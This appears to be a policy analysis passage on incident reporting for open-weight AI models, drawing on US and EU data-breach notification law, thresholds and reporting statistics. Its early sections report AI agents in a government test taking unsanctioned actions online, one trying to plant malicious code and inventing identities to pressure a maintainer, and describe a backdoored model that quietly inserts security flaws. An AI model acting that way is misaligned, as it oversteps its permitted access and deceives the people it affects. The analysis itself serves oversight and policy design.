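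Whether this was an unreported capability depends on what Z.AI had already disclosed, and the same question would be hard to settle for many models. Chae and colleagues found that model cards often contain general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", with no details of how anyone tested it or where it failed. When disclosures are this vague, nearly any specific finding could count as new. Almost everything a researcher finds by fine-tuning would count too, since hardly any developers report fine-tuning tests.

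Some findings only confirm that a model performs about as well as its competitors. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The evaluators found it competitive with leading closed models on structured cybersecurity tasks but weaker at discovering and exploiting flaws. An authority might want to know this, but would learn little from receiving it as an incident report.

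The recorded date of a capability's discovery is usually the date someone published it or told the developer. But the capability has been available to everyone since release, so an attacker could have found it months earlier and kept quiet.

### Tampered files

Tampering resembles a data breach more than the other four events do. In the simplest case, an intruder replaces the official file on a hosting platform, but an attacker can also tamper with a model without breaking into anything. Suppose a popular model is too large for most home computers, so volunteers upload compressed versions. Without touching the developer's files, an attacker uploads another version under nearly the same name. The attacker has trained it to write sound code except in certain projects, where it quietly adds a security flaw.

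Casper and colleagues warn that many people often modify and redistribute an open-weight model, and any of them could add a backdoor (hidden harmful behaviour). The hosting platform can date the upload and delete the file, but it cannot delete copies and derivatives already in use.

### Models that act against the person running them

The best-documented examples involve closed models. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with AI agents based on seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to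 pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It stresses that the public can't obtain the models in that configuration, but anyone can set up the same conditions with an open-weight model. AISI also had a security team that noticed unusual outgoing traffic and stopped the tests within about an hour, which few people running a downloaded model could match.

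Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their risk framework because they saw no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. That is reasonable for comparing open with closed release, but it doesn't show how often published models act against their users.

### Open models and cyberattacks in late 2026

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the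 simulations as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had fewer of them, and the simulated networks had no active defenders.

Other estimates vary with the test and the date. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on Epoch AI's index of cyber capability in October. For general ability, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind on December 3. AISI tested the same model's hacking skills on three new simulated networks and reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, and that the cyber gap had broadly held since July. Even if the gap stays steady, the models that anyone can download keep getting more capable.

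Price also matters to attackers. At the developers' advertised rates, one long attempt at the 32-step attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far as the other two.

Criminals are already using such models. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC attributed the attackers' greater speed and lower costs largely to automated hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Because this groups open models with illicitly resold access to closed ones, it doesn't show how many of the attacks involved open weights.

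### Whether only additional harm should count

Defenders of open release argue that much of this harm would have happened anyway. They want to count only marginal risk, meaning how much a model increases risk beyond what is already within reach. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes the concept this way and credits it to a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues. If a fraudster writes phishing emails with a downloaded model but could have written them just as well with a free chatbot, publishing the weights has added almost no risk.

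In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to the "High" level, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. It answered no to both, partly because another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss-120b on most of the biology tests.

The NCSC's account of recent attacks also gives the argument some support. Its staff wrote that the tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to", and that established security practice would have prevented nearly everything they had seen. But they described "an uplift in capability", because the tools work faster and search more thoroughly than people, and cost little to run at scale. An attacker who uses old methods on a hundred times as many victims causes more harm, even though each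 attack looks familiar.

Marginal risk is also difficult to measure because, as Zhang notes, people often can't agree on what would have happened without the new model. Wallace and colleagues compared their altered gpt-oss with rival open-weight models that they hadn't fine-tuned, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those rivals. They also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could push open models to dangerous levels without any single release looking important. For example, if ten developers in turn each raised the best available score by three points, it would rise by thirty in total.

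A developer forecasts marginal risk before release, and incident reports are one way to check that forecast. If the law required reports only of additional harm, a developer would have to work out what the attacker would have done without the model before it knew whether to file. The authority would then never see many of the cases it needed to establish a baseline. Marginal risk is a better guide to release decisions than to reporting, though it is a good reason to exempt from reporting the routine misuse that almost any model could assist.

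Open weights also help defenders. Tse and colleagues point out that security teams can adapt open-weight models and run them on their own machines, without depending on a few closed providers. The argument is stronger than the measured evidence for it. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the head of the NCSC credits AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and notes that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in a month. But he was speaking of AI in general, and closed models may have done much of that work.

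In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisited his position in October after a wave of critical security flaws became public. He took reports of overstretched incident responders as a sign that the system was working, since more people were coming in to patch software. Zhang is less optimistic, citing an early poll of experts that suggests AI may favour attackers in the short term. Defenders have to guard every way in, while an attacker needs only one. Whether AI favours attackers or defenders matters mainly for deciding whether to publish a model. Even a model that helps thousands of defenders can contribute to an attack that an authority needs to know about.

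### Tracing harm to a model

Investigators can usually examine the malicious code, messages and network traffic from an attack, but seldom the model. The hacking software that the NCSC described works with an open model or with resold access to a closed one, and the victim's records may look the same in both cases. If the attacker used a closed model, its provider may have logs that confirm this, but no such central log exists for a model running on the attacker's own computer. Tse and colleagues add that users can remove or avoid the markers that would identify a model's output.

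Even having the attacker's copy may not be enough to trace its origins. Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose in any standard form which other models shaped theirs, such as through training on another model's output. Researchers have methods for inferring a model's ancestry from its weights, but an attacker has reason to withhold or delete those weights.

Sometimes no single model is responsible for a harm. Wallace and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker can split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts and give them to different models. Conversely, Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in one base model can cause failures across all the products built on it, and the people affected may not know that their cases are connected.

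Even when investigators know which model an attacker used, they may not be able to show that it made a difference. Several open-weight models scored within a few points of one another on the biology tests for gpt-oss, so an attacker who lacked one could probably have used another. A trigger that covers harm a model "caused" would therefore raise the questions of which model the attacker used and whether the harm depended on it.

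Attribution is hardest for malicious use, because investigators start from the harm and have to work backwards to the model. A researcher who discovers a new capability knows which weights she tested, and when a file has been tampered with, the platform knows which file it hosted. A person who loses control of an agent will usually know which model he installed, even if he doesn't know who altered it before him.

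## Defining the event: access, acquisition and exposure in breach-notification law

A breach-notification statute has to define what an unauthorized person must do with personal data before a company has to warn anyone. Most American states require acquisition, meaning that the person obtained the data. A few require only access, meaning that the person got into the data. The choice can determine whether a company must report a ransomware attack or an employee who looked at records without permission.

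### Reading the papers or taking them

*Understanding Access vs. Acquisition*, a column by the law firm Troutman Pepper, explains the difference with a burglar. A burglar who reads the documents on a desk and leaves them there has accessed them, while one who carries them off in a box has acquired them, even if he never looked at them. On a computer, opening a file would probably count as access, and copying or downloading it as acquisition.

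California's statute covers "unauthorized acquisition of computerized data", while Florida's covers "unauthorized access of data in electronic form". Florida's legislators adopted this wording in 2014, when they repealed the state's earlier breach section.

Hayes (2020), in *Comparative Analysis of Data Breach Laws*, compared the statutes of all 50 states and the District of Columbia at the end of 2018. She found that 50 of the 51 mentioned acquisition and 16 mentioned access. Her list of access states omits Florida, and New York has since added access to its definition, so a current count should include 18 states. Thirteen of these states require both access and acquisition. This rarely differs from requiring acquisition alone, since anyone who copies a file has nearly always accessed it too.

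| What the definition requires | Where |
|---|---|
| Acquisition | 32 states, including California, and the District of Columbia |
| Both access and acquisition | 13 states, including Arizona and Hawaii |
| Access is enough | Connecticut, Florida, New Jersey, New York and Rhode Island; also Puerto Rico |

In general, 45 states define a breach by the acquisition of information and five by access to it. Hayes notes that Maine and North Carolina also count the unauthorised release of information, and that Maine and Massachusetts also count unauthorised use.

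State laws may be shifting from acquisition towards access. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Proposed Model Data Breach Notification Law* (2024) cites New York's change as a possible sign of this. In California, AB 346, a bill from the 2021–22 session, would have changed "acquired" to "acquired or accessed" in the rules for state agencies. California's rule for businesses still depends on acquisition, according to IAPP's *US State Breach Notification Chart* (updated March 2026).

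The terms "access" and "acquisition" are less precise than they look. Troutman Pepper says that only New York defines either one. The Sedona Conference cites a court decision from 2000 which held, under a federal computer-crime law, that someone who sends an email accesses every computer it passes through.

The applicable breach-notification law depends on where the affected customers live, so a company can't simply follow the law of its home state (Bisogni, 2016, *Proving Limits of State Data Breach Notification Laws*). If an intruder opens a file but doesn't copy it, the company might have to notify its customers in Florida but not those in California, even though the same file held both groups' details.

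### Which data counts

A breach is reportable only if it involves the kinds of data the statute covers. Hayes describes a standard formula that combines a person's name with a Social Security number, a driver's licence number, or financial account details and the means to get into the account. States have added to this list at different speeds. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026) surveyed the laws in force on January 1, 2026, and found that 22 states explicitly cover biometric data such as fingerprints, 24 cover medical information and only nine cover paper records.

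Small differences in these lists can determine whether a company must give notice. In Minnesota, a stolen list of account numbers may not require notice unless it also contains names, while in Wisconsin the numbers alone can be enough, according to *A Legal Guide to Privacy and Data Security 2026* (2026). Michigan's identity-theft law treats biometric data as identifying information, but Hayes found that its breach-notification law does not. Misusing stolen fingerprints could therefore be a crime in Michigan even if the company that lost them had no duty to report the loss.

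The Sedona Conference criticises the statutory lists of data types for being static. When criminals find a use for a new kind of data, companies have no duty to report its loss until legislators amend the statute. The lists also give companies more reason to protect listed data than other data. The Sedona Conference proposes a broad, two-tier definition covering any information about an identifiable person. Critics could object that companies would no longer know in advance which losses they had to report.

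### Ransomware with no clear evidence of copying

Suppose a clinic finds that an attacker has encrypted 5,000 patient records and demanded payment. The clinic's logs show that the malicious program ran but not whether it sent any files out.

Under an ordinary acquisition statute, the clinic has to ask whether it reasonably believes that the attacker obtained the records. It could argue that the attacker encrypted the records but that it has no reason to believe they were taken, and send no letters. The case for notice is stronger under an access statute, because the attacker's program must have opened each file to encrypt it. The clinic might still object that no person had read anything.

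Health providers must also follow HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, which covers "acquisition, access, use, or disclosure" of patient data that the law doesn't permit and that compromises the data's security or privacy. This wide wording still left people unsure about ransomware. *When do covered entities need to report ransomware incidents to HHS* (2016) reports that people at a health-privacy conference that March gave differing answers when asked whether an attack that merely locked data was reportable. A spokeswoman for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) replied with the general rule that an impermissible use or disclosure is presumed to be a breach.

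In guidance that the American Hospital Association reported in July 2016 (AHA 2016), HHS settled much of the question of whether a ransomware attack counts as a breach. Its *Fact Sheet* treats records encrypted by ransomware as acquired because unauthorised people "have taken possession or control of the information". HHS then presumes a breach unless the provider can demonstrate a "low probability" that the attack compromised the data.

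To do so, the provider must assess at least four factors:

- what information the records contained, and how easily someone could identify the patients from it
- who the unauthorised person was
- whether that person actually acquired or viewed the information
- how far the provider has reduced the risk.

HHS uses "acquired" in two senses for ransomware attacks. Locking the records counts as acquisition under the definition, but the provider can still argue at the next stage that nobody actually acquired them, for example by identifying the exact strain of ransomware and showing that it doesn't copy files. HHS also allows providers to consider whether the attack made records unavailable or corrupted them, since either can endanger patients. A provider can cite good backups as evidence that it reduced this risk.

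HIPAA's presumption matters most when evidence is missing. If a company under California's general statute can't tell whether anyone copied its data, it can argue that it doesn't have to send notice. A hospital in the same position under HIPAA has to notify its patients, because it bears the burden of proof and must keep documents to support its conclusion.

Many of these cases have since become easier to classify because attackers now steal data as well as lock it. BakerHostetler's *2026 Data Security Incident Response Report* (2026) draws on more than 1,250 incidents the law firm handled in 2025. In 64% of the ransomware and extortion cases, attackers stole data and the client had to notify individuals. Some attackers no longer encrypt anything. The firm's clients may have had more serious incidents than most companies, but the figures suggest that an acquisition trigger now covers most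 ransomware attacks on such clients.

### An employee who looks but takes nothing

Suppose a hospital clerk looks up a neighbour's medical record out of curiosity and then closes it. She had a valid password but no work reason to open the file.

This is unauthorised access under Florida's definition. The state exempts employees who view data in good faith, but only if they don't use it for a purpose unrelated to the business. But Florida might not require the business to notify the neighbour, because its separate risk-of-harm test covers identity theft and other financial harm, and the neighbour's likely injury is embarrassment.

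Under California's general statute, the clerk has probably not acquired anything unless she printed or photographed the record. But the IAPP chart shows that California has a separate rule for licensed clinics, hospitals and similar providers. They must report any unlawful or unauthorised access to a patient's medical information to the patient and the state's health department, generally within 15 business days. Legislators evidently thought that merely looking at a medical file was harmful enough to report. HIPAA's definition of a breach also includes access.

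An access trigger only helps if somebody notices the access. In 12 of the letters Bisogni studied, the company gave dates for both an insider breach and its discovery, and the average gap was about 250 days, compared with 18 days for lost or stolen devices. Twelve letters are too few for a reliable average, but a longer gap for insiders makes sense, since an employee with a valid password leaves few signs that anything is wrong.

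### A database left open with no log of visitors

Suppose a retailer discovers that a wrong setting has left a customer database open to anyone on the internet for six months. The retailer kept no record of visitors, so nobody can tell whether a stranger found the database.

The choice between access and acquisition matters less here than it did for the clinic or the hospital. The retailer knows that a stranger could have opened the database or copied the data, but has no particular reason to believe that anyone did. Either kind of trigger could leave this exposure unreported unless a regulator decides that six months on the open internet is itself grounds for a reasonable belief. The Sedona Conference points out that statutes using the "reasonable belief" standard give no examples of what satisfies it.

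Puerto Rico's wording comes closest to covering exposure. Its definition of a breach includes situations where someone detects that "access has been permitted to unauthorized persons", which could describe an open database even if nobody visited it. But the situation must also have compromised the data's security, confidentiality or integrity.

Some companies notify customers in doubtful cases anyway. Bisogni quotes a 2014 letter in which the financial company Ameriprise, after someone broke into an office and set it on fire, told customers that "it is not known if your information was taken". A restaurant-delivery service in San Diego wrote to customers after learning that changes to its ordering software could have let a stranger obtain their card details. The four states in Bisogni's study all had acquisition triggers, so these companies either interpreted "reasonable belief" broadly or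 preferred to be careful.

The open database also shows how a trigger can discourage record-keeping. If a company must report only the copying it can prove, it may be better off without the logs that would prove it. This is one reason the Sedona Conference's model law uses unauthorised access as its trigger, because access takes less evidence to prove. But a company with no logs can't prove access either, so the change only reduces the incentive to avoid keeping them. A presumption like HHS's would go further, because the company would need logs to avoid sending notices.

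The Sedona Conference doesn't want companies to report every incident because it worries that people who get too many notices will ignore the important ones. It cites an academic who calls this "data breach fatigue". Its model law therefore combines the broad word "access" with exceptions, including one for employees acting in good faith and one for data that a stranger can't read. The rest of the definition would have to exclude much of what "access" covers.

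### How much the definition changes the number of notices

An access trigger can be expected to produce more notices than an acquisition trigger, but there is little direct evidence of how many more. Hayes compares the wording of the laws rather than their results. The best test would be to count notices in a state such as Florida or New York before and after it changed its definition, but neither Bisogni nor the Sedona Conference reports such a comparison.

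Bisogni studied 445 breach-notification letters, excluding duplicates, that companies sent to customers in 2014. The letters came from the websites of the Attorneys General of California, Maryland, New Hampshire and Vermont, the only states that published them in full that year. Their number was equivalent to 57% of the 783 breaches that the non-profit Identity Theft Resource Center recorded nationwide in 2014, though the four states had only about 15% of the country's residents and 14% of its firms.

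Bisogni takes this as a sign that many breaches elsewhere never came to light. The comparison has a weakness, because a national company that loses its customer list will write to people in all four states, so a small group of states can reveal a large share of the country's breaches. He partly answers this by noting that about 15% of the letters came from local businesses, such as gyms and medical centres. Similar businesses in other states presumably had breaches too, but hardly any of those breaches are on public record.

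A breach may be missing from the record because the company told no one, or because it notified its customers as the law requires but the news didn't spread beyond them. The study can't distinguish these cases. It also can't compare triggers, because none of its four states required notification for access alone.

The study shows that filing rules affect the count. Companies sent 250 of the letters to Maryland and only 169 to California, which has several times as many residents. California's 500-person threshold for filing with the Attorney General probably accounts for much of the difference. In 2014, 18 states required companies to tell the Attorney General about breaches, and six published the letters or a list of breaches. By 2026, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, 36 states required a report to the Attorney General or another agency, and 21 published the notices. A rise in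 published notices over those years could therefore come from more states publishing them, even if the number of breaches and the definitions stayed the same.

BakerHostetler's caseload gives a rough idea of how many incidents the whole trigger filters out. Clients sent notices in 482 matters, or 38% of the total. The other 62% include incidents in which no stranger reached any covered data, and others that fell outside a definition or were exempt under a harm test. The firm doesn't separate these groups, so the figure shows only that most of these incidents led to no notice.

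Bisogni also found that many letters were of limited use to recipients. Only 166 of the 445 gave both the date of the breach and the date of its discovery, and 70 gave neither. Where companies gave dates, notices went out on average 38 days after discovery and 133 days after the breach. Many letters also played down the risk, with phrases such as "we have no reason to believe" that anyone had misused the data. Bisogni argues for stricter rules on content, including a requirement to give both dates, so that customers can judge how long they were exposed.

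### What loss of custody stood in for

California's legislators wanted their breach-notification law to protect people from identity theft. A company that has lost a customer list can't see a thief open a credit card in a customer's name, but it may be able to tell that somebody took the list. The legislators therefore based the duty to notify on loss of custody, as a proxy for the danger to the people on the list.

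Acquisition has always been an imperfect proxy for harm. A stranger may acquire a file and do no harm with it, and an employee may do serious harm with a record she only read. States that moved from acquisition to access, and HHS with its presumption of breach, were trying to tie the reportable event more closely to the risk of harm. They could do this while still defining the event as something that happened to data in a company's care.

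California's AI law also uses access as a stand-in for danger when it lists "unauthorized access" to a model's weights and their "exfiltration". Neither is worth reporting when the weights are public, but the danger remains, so the trigger has to describe it more directly, for example as harmful use or a newly discovered capability. Maine and Massachusetts offer a modest precedent, since their definitions of a breach include unauthorised use.

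The analogy fails in two respects. A legislature can list in advance the kinds of data that are dangerous to lose, because thieves use Social Security numbers in much the same ways every time, but nobody can write an equally reliable list for model weights, whose dangers may be discovered only when outsiders test or retrain the model. A presumption like HHS's would not suit published models either. It works for hospitals because ransomware attacks are exceptional, but strangers hold every published model from the day of its release. The same presumption would therefore make every release reportable, including those of harmless models.

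## Harm thresholds and their effect on over- and under-reporting

An organisation that loses control of data seldom knows whether anyone will come to harm, so a reporting law has to say what the organisation must do while it is unsure. The presumption that HHS applies to ransomware is one way to do this. Other laws require a report regardless of harm, require one only if the organisation finds that harm is likely, or use a test of financial importance designed for investors.

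| Threshold | Example | What the holder does if it can't tell whether harm will follow |
|---|---|---|
| None | California's breach statute for businesses | Notifies, because harm is irrelevant |
| Presumption of harm that the holder must rebut | The US health rule since 2013 | Notifies, unless it can show a low probability that the data were compromised |
| Likely harm that the holder must find | The US health rule from 2009 to 2013 | Sends no notice |
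| Financial materiality | The US rule for companies listed on the stock market | Files nothing until it concludes that investors would consider the incident important |

Suppose a hospital emails the test results of 40 patients to a wrong address, and nobody there replies. If the law has no harm threshold, the hospital must notify the patients. If the law presumes that a breach is reportable unless the hospital shows otherwise, it probably still has to notify them, because it can't show that the stranger deleted the email unread. If notification is required only when the hospital finds that harm is likely, it can tell nobody, on the grounds that nothing suggests misuse. Under a materiality test it would file nothing, since 40 test results would hardly affect an investor's decision.

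### Who decides whether harm is likely

Most American states let a company skip notice if it judges the risk to its customers to be low. The Sedona Conference compares their tests, and small differences in wording affect whether a company must give notice when the risk is unclear. In New Jersey, a business may stay silent only if it establishes that misuse is not reasonably possible, which amounts to a presumption in favor of notice. Indiana requires notice if the database owner knows, or should know, that the breach has led or could lead to identity deception, identity theft or fraud. An owner with no evidence either way has a better argument for silence in Indiana than in New Jersey, although "could" is easy to satisfy and "should know" prevents the owner from avoiding the duty by not investigating.

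The Sedona Conference objects that words such as "substantial", "material" and "reasonably" mean different things to different readers, and that some statutes never define harm. It expects companies to resolve the uncertainty in their own favour. The company that lost the data usually decides alone whether harm is likely, and it pays for the notification letters if it decides that it is.

Some states involve officials when a company decides not to notify its customers. In Vermont, a company that believes misuse is not reasonably possible must tell the Attorney General so before it can skip notification. Alaska has a similar rule, and Florida requires the company to consult law enforcement. The Sedona Conference takes these provisions as further evidence that the harm tests are too vague. The provisions are also useful because they create a record outside the company of its decision not to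 warn anyone, which an official can question.

Under the Sedona Conference's model law, a company would have to notify people of a breach involving Social Security numbers, sensitive health information or login details unless it determined that harm was unlikely. For less sensitive data, such as a date of birth or a mother's maiden name, it would have to notify them only if it determined that harm was likely.

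A law on AI models could divide them in a similar way. If pre-release tests showed that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the law could presume that any misuse involving biology was serious. The developer of a small translation model would report only harm that it judged likely. But the law would have to let models move between the groups as outsiders discovered new dangers.

### The US health rule before and after 2013

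HHS issued its first breach rule in August 2009, and it took effect for health providers on September 23. The rule counted misuse of a patient's records as a breach only if it posed a "significant risk of harm". A provider that found no such risk owed no notice. In January 2013 HHS replaced this test with a presumption of breach.

HHS presented the change as a clarification. *At long last HHS unveils modifications to the HIPAA privacy security enforcement* (2013), a post on DataBreaches.net, reports that comments on the first rule had shown HHS that its wording didn't match its intention, which was for providers to notify patients by default. The law firm Verrill saw a bigger change, writing that the presumption "effectively turns the prior rule on its head". Verrill also noted that a provider now had to assess the risk even when the misuse never went beyond its own staff.

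The presumption of breach probably made some minor incidents easier to report than to dismiss. If a clerk mailed one patient's bill to another patient, the provider could previously note that it saw no significant risk and close the matter. To do so now without notifying the patient, it has to carry out and document a risk assessment, which may take longer than writing the notification letter.

Reports to the government rose. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* for 2024 gives the figures from 2020 onwards, and the 2019 figures can be calculated from its growth rates. The office's first such report gives the 2010 figures. For 2011 and 2012, the numbers of small breaches come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *New HIPAA Reports to Congress Shed Light on OCR Enforcement* (2014), and the numbers of large breaches come from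 AAPC's *Learn 3 Big Lessons From the HITECH Annual Reports*.

| Year | Test in force | Reports of breaches affecting fewer than 500 people | Reports of breaches affecting 500 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Significant risk of harm | More than 25,000 | 207 |
| 2011 | Significant risk of harm | 25,705 | 236 |
| 2012 | Significant risk of harm | 21,194 | 222 |
| 2019 | Presumption of breach | About 63,000 | About 408 |
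| 2020 | Presumption of breach | 66,509 | 656 |
| 2021 | Presumption of breach | 63,571 | 609 |
| 2022 | Presumption of breach | 63,966 | 626 |
| 2023 | Presumption of breach | 68,315 | 732 |
| 2024 | Presumption of breach | 74,299 | 663 |

Between 2012 and 2019, reports of small breaches tripled while reports of large ones less than doubled. The new test would produce this pattern if it mainly brought in minor cases that providers used to dismiss.

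The causes of the breaches support the same conclusion. Hacking caused 12 of the 207 large breaches in 2010 and 534 of the 663 in 2024. Large breaches from other causes fell from 195 to 129. The categories changed somewhat between the two reports, but hacking seems to account for all of the growth. A hospital could hardly have dismissed an attack on that scale as harmless under either test.

By contrast, hacking caused only 885 small breaches in 2024, while 94% involved unauthorised access or disclosure. Typical cases included a letter sent to the wrong patient and an employee who looked up a relative's record. A provider using the old test could plausibly have found no significant risk of harm in many of these cases.

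The counts can't prove that the new test caused the rise, because every provider in the country switched at the same time, leaving no group on the old test for comparison. Providers may also have become better at noticing mistakes over those seven years, or more used to filing reports. Even before 2013, the counts included incidents that providers chose to report although an exception might have applied, as the HHS Office for Civil Rights explained in its first report.

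The number of reports can also change sharply while the rule stays the same. Reports of large breaches rose by 61% in 2020 and by 58% between 2017 and 2021, according to The Hill's *Reported HIPAA complaints and breaches shot up from 2017 to 2021*. Because each hospital remains responsible for notifying its own patients, one hacked contractor can lead to reports from many hospitals.

Breach totals also depend on the counting method. HIPAA Journal points out that the official total of 609 large breaches for 2021 covers those that occurred in or continued into that year. The government's public website lists 714 for 2021 because it counts breaches by the date they were reported.

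The 2013 rules introduced the presumption and, at the same time, imposed stricter privacy duties on the contractors that handle patient data for hospitals and insurers. Niam Yaraghi and Ram Gopal studied the effect of these duties in *Role of HIPAA Omnibus Rules in Reducing Frequency of Medical Data Breaches*. They used reports from October 2009 to August 2017 to compare the trend in contractors' breaches before and after the change. According to Brookings, they estimated that the rules prevented 165 breaches, which could have affected nearly 17 million people.

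The same rules may therefore have raised the share of breaches that providers reported while lowering the number that happened at contractors. Yaraghi and Gopal also had to rely on reports, so a contractor that hid a breach to avoid the new penalties would look the same in their data as one that had prevented it.

### Estimating the breaches that nobody reported

Under-reporting is harder to measure than over-reporting, because unreported breaches can't be counted directly. In *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*, Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten (2017) tried to infer the extent of under-reporting from differences between states. They used 1,502 breaches from 2014 and 2015 on the Identity Theft Resource Center's list, which includes breaches reported by the media as well as those published by officials. They grouped the breaches by state, year and sector, and compared each total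 with the number of firms.

They then used a regression for count data to test whether the rate of reported breaches varied with features of each state's law, including an exemption for breaches unlikely to cause harm. The method assumes that firms in the same sector are equally likely to suffer a breach in every state, so that the remaining differences reflect the law.

States with a harm exemption had 21% fewer reported breaches than states without one (95% confidence interval 3% to 35%). Reported breaches were 43% higher where the Attorney General published companies' notices, and 34% higher where companies had to inform credit agencies. Neither caps on penalties nor a right for customers to sue made a clear difference.

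Bisogni and colleagues also estimated how many breaches would have become publicly known in 2015 if every state had published notices, required companies to inform credit agencies and abolished the harm exemption. Their model predicted 1,264, compared with the 781 on the list. Abolishing the exemption would have added 17% to the actual count and the other two changes together 46%, which suggests that the lack of publicity hid more breaches than the harm exemption did.

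The result for the harm exemption is weaker than it looks. Bisogni and colleagues ran the model again without finance and business because those sectors contain the most companies operating in several states. The exemption's coefficient went from −0.231 to 0.017, practically zero, although they reported that the direction of the effects stayed the same. Leaving out finance alone made almost no difference, so the finding depends on retail and other businesses.

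Another version of the model, which let the effect vary by sector, supports this reading. In retail and other businesses, states with the exemption had about half as many reported breaches as states without it, but there was almost no difference in health care or education.

This could mean that retailers use the exemption freely, while hospitals gain little from it because they have to follow the federal rule anyway. But that doesn't explain the result for schools. The data may also be misleading because the list records each breach in the state where the company has its headquarters. A retailer based in a state with an exemption still has to notify its customers in California, so the apparent effect could partly reflect where large retailers are based.

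The estimate also leaves out breaches that companies never detected, and changing the harm threshold would not bring those to light.

### Europe's low bar

The GDPR sets one threshold for telling the regulator about a breach and a higher one for telling the people affected. A company must notify its national regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It has to tell the people affected only if the breach is likely to put their rights and freedoms at high risk.

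Bisogni and colleagues predicted in 2017, a year before the GDPR applied, that its breach-notification rule would produce too many reports. A company would have only three days to decide whether to report, and since European regulators did not publish notifications, filing one just in case would do little harm to its reputation. They pointed to the Netherlands, which recorded 2,300 breach reports in the first quarter of 2017, more than their upper estimate for the whole United States in a year.

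The comparison is unfair to the Dutch because the American estimate covers only breaches that became public. By 2019, American health providers alone were sending HHS more than 60,000 reports of small breaches a year, which HHS does not publish. The Dutch figure still shows how many reports an authority can expect when the reporting threshold is low and reports are kept private. Bisogni and colleagues suggested that regulators publish notifications after a grace period, so that the public would get some benefit from them.

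In September 2018 James Dipple-Johnstone, Britain's deputy information commissioner, complained that companies were over-reporting, as had been predicted. His office was getting about 500 calls a week about breaches, and roughly a third concerned incidents that did not meet the threshold. Some companies reported incidents simply to be open about them, and others believed they had to report everything.

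In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that companies should have to notify the regulator of a breach only when it was likely to result in a high risk to people, and should have 96 hours to do so. This would reduce the number of minor reports, but it would also change what happens when a company can't tell how serious a breach is. The GDPR's original wording requires the company to report such a breach, but under the proposal it could argue that it had not found a high risk. The regulator would then not hear about many uncertain cases as well as trivial ones, and the only record of them might be in the company's internal files.

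### A test written for investors

Since December 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, has required listed companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a form for announcing important events to investors. An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, and it must not unreasonably delay that decision.

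Some companies began using Item 1.05 for incidents they had not judged material, although a threshold this high might be expected to produce too few filings. In January 2024, Microsoft used it to disclose that a state-backed hacking group had broken into its corporate email, while saying the incident had not had a material impact on its operations.

In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who headed the SEC division that reviews company filings, asked companies to stop using the Form 8-K item for material cybersecurity incidents to report incidents they hadn't determined to be material. He wanted them to report those under a different item of the same form, so that investors could tell which incidents mattered. Over-reporting therefore depends on more than how high the threshold is. A company that fears a regulator will later question its judgement has reason to file early, even if the rule doesn't require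 it to.

Materiality would be a poor threshold for harm from open-weight models. It measures what an incident costs the company's shareholders, and a developer that gives its weights away may lose nothing when others misuse them. A serious injury to someone outside the company would count only if it threatened the company with a lawsuit or lost business. Many developers of open-weight models aren't listed in the United States anyway.

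### What else makes companies report too much or too little

Experience with breach notification suggests that whether a developer reports a doubtful case will also depend on who sees the report. If reporting leads to publicity, the developer has a reason to interpret the threshold narrowly. If the report goes privately to an authority, as incident reports do under California's SB 53, a cautious developer has more reason to file when in doubt. SB 53's harm levels are so high that doubtful cases should be rare, but a lower threshold could produce many more of them.

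The health figures support Arnold and Llerena's view that short forms make a wide trigger tolerable, since small clinics and large hospitals together file tens of thousands of reports a year. But someone still has to read the reports, so a low threshold moves much of the work from the reporter to the authority.

Customers may tire of frequent warning letters, but an authority can handle many minor reports if it can sort them. It may learn from the total even if it never reads most of them.

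### Separate tracks for large and small breaches

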